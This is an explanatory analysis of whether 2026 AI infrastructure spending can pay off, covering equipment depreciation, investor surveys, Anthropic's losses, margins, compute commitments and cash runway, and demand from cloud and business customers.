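Suppose equipment bought in 2026 for $740 billion lasts five years. Its owners would have to earn about $148 billion a year from it to recover the purchase price, before paying for power and staff or making a profit. If they bought the same amount of equipment every year, they would eventually have to earn $740 billion a year. Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute. If OpenAI spends about the same, the two together cover only about half of the $148 billion.

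PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a November survey by Bank of America in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big technology companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending.

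*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss, losing $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Revenue growth slowed from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The reported net loss of $104 billion for nine months is much less informative, because most of it is an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising share price. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) points out that the company needs revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has promised to spend on compute, and that demand for its products may be close to saturation.

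The strongest reply is that serving customers is profitable. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Most of its compute went to training and research, which it could cut back if it had to. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But high margins are easier to achieve while compute is scarce, and Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new equipment arrives before the revenue it will support.

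Anthropic could also survive a long pause in its growth. It has committed to spending $900.9 billion, mostly on compute, of which about $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, the company would have $66 billion left after partner fees and marketing, which take about 19%. It would then be short by about $40 billion a year, or roughly $170 billion over four and a quarter years. The company had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its listing and the suppliers' investment brought in more than $100 billion. That would cover the shortfall until the end of 2030 and leave about $60 billion for wages and everything else. However, half the commitments would remain, and a company with no growth would find it hard to raise more money.

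A pause would hurt the owners of the data centres sooner. They are building for customers who expect to need several times as much compute, and those customers would stop placing new orders if they stopped growing. The owners do have other uses for the equipment. Meta, for example, uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in the third quarter to $46 billion, and Microsoft's grew 48%, so outside demand for computing is still rising fast.

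Whether AI spending keeps rising depends on businesses. Between May and July, PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. It found that 73% expected to increase their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. The heaviest business spenders on Ramp cut back in August, after the survey ended.
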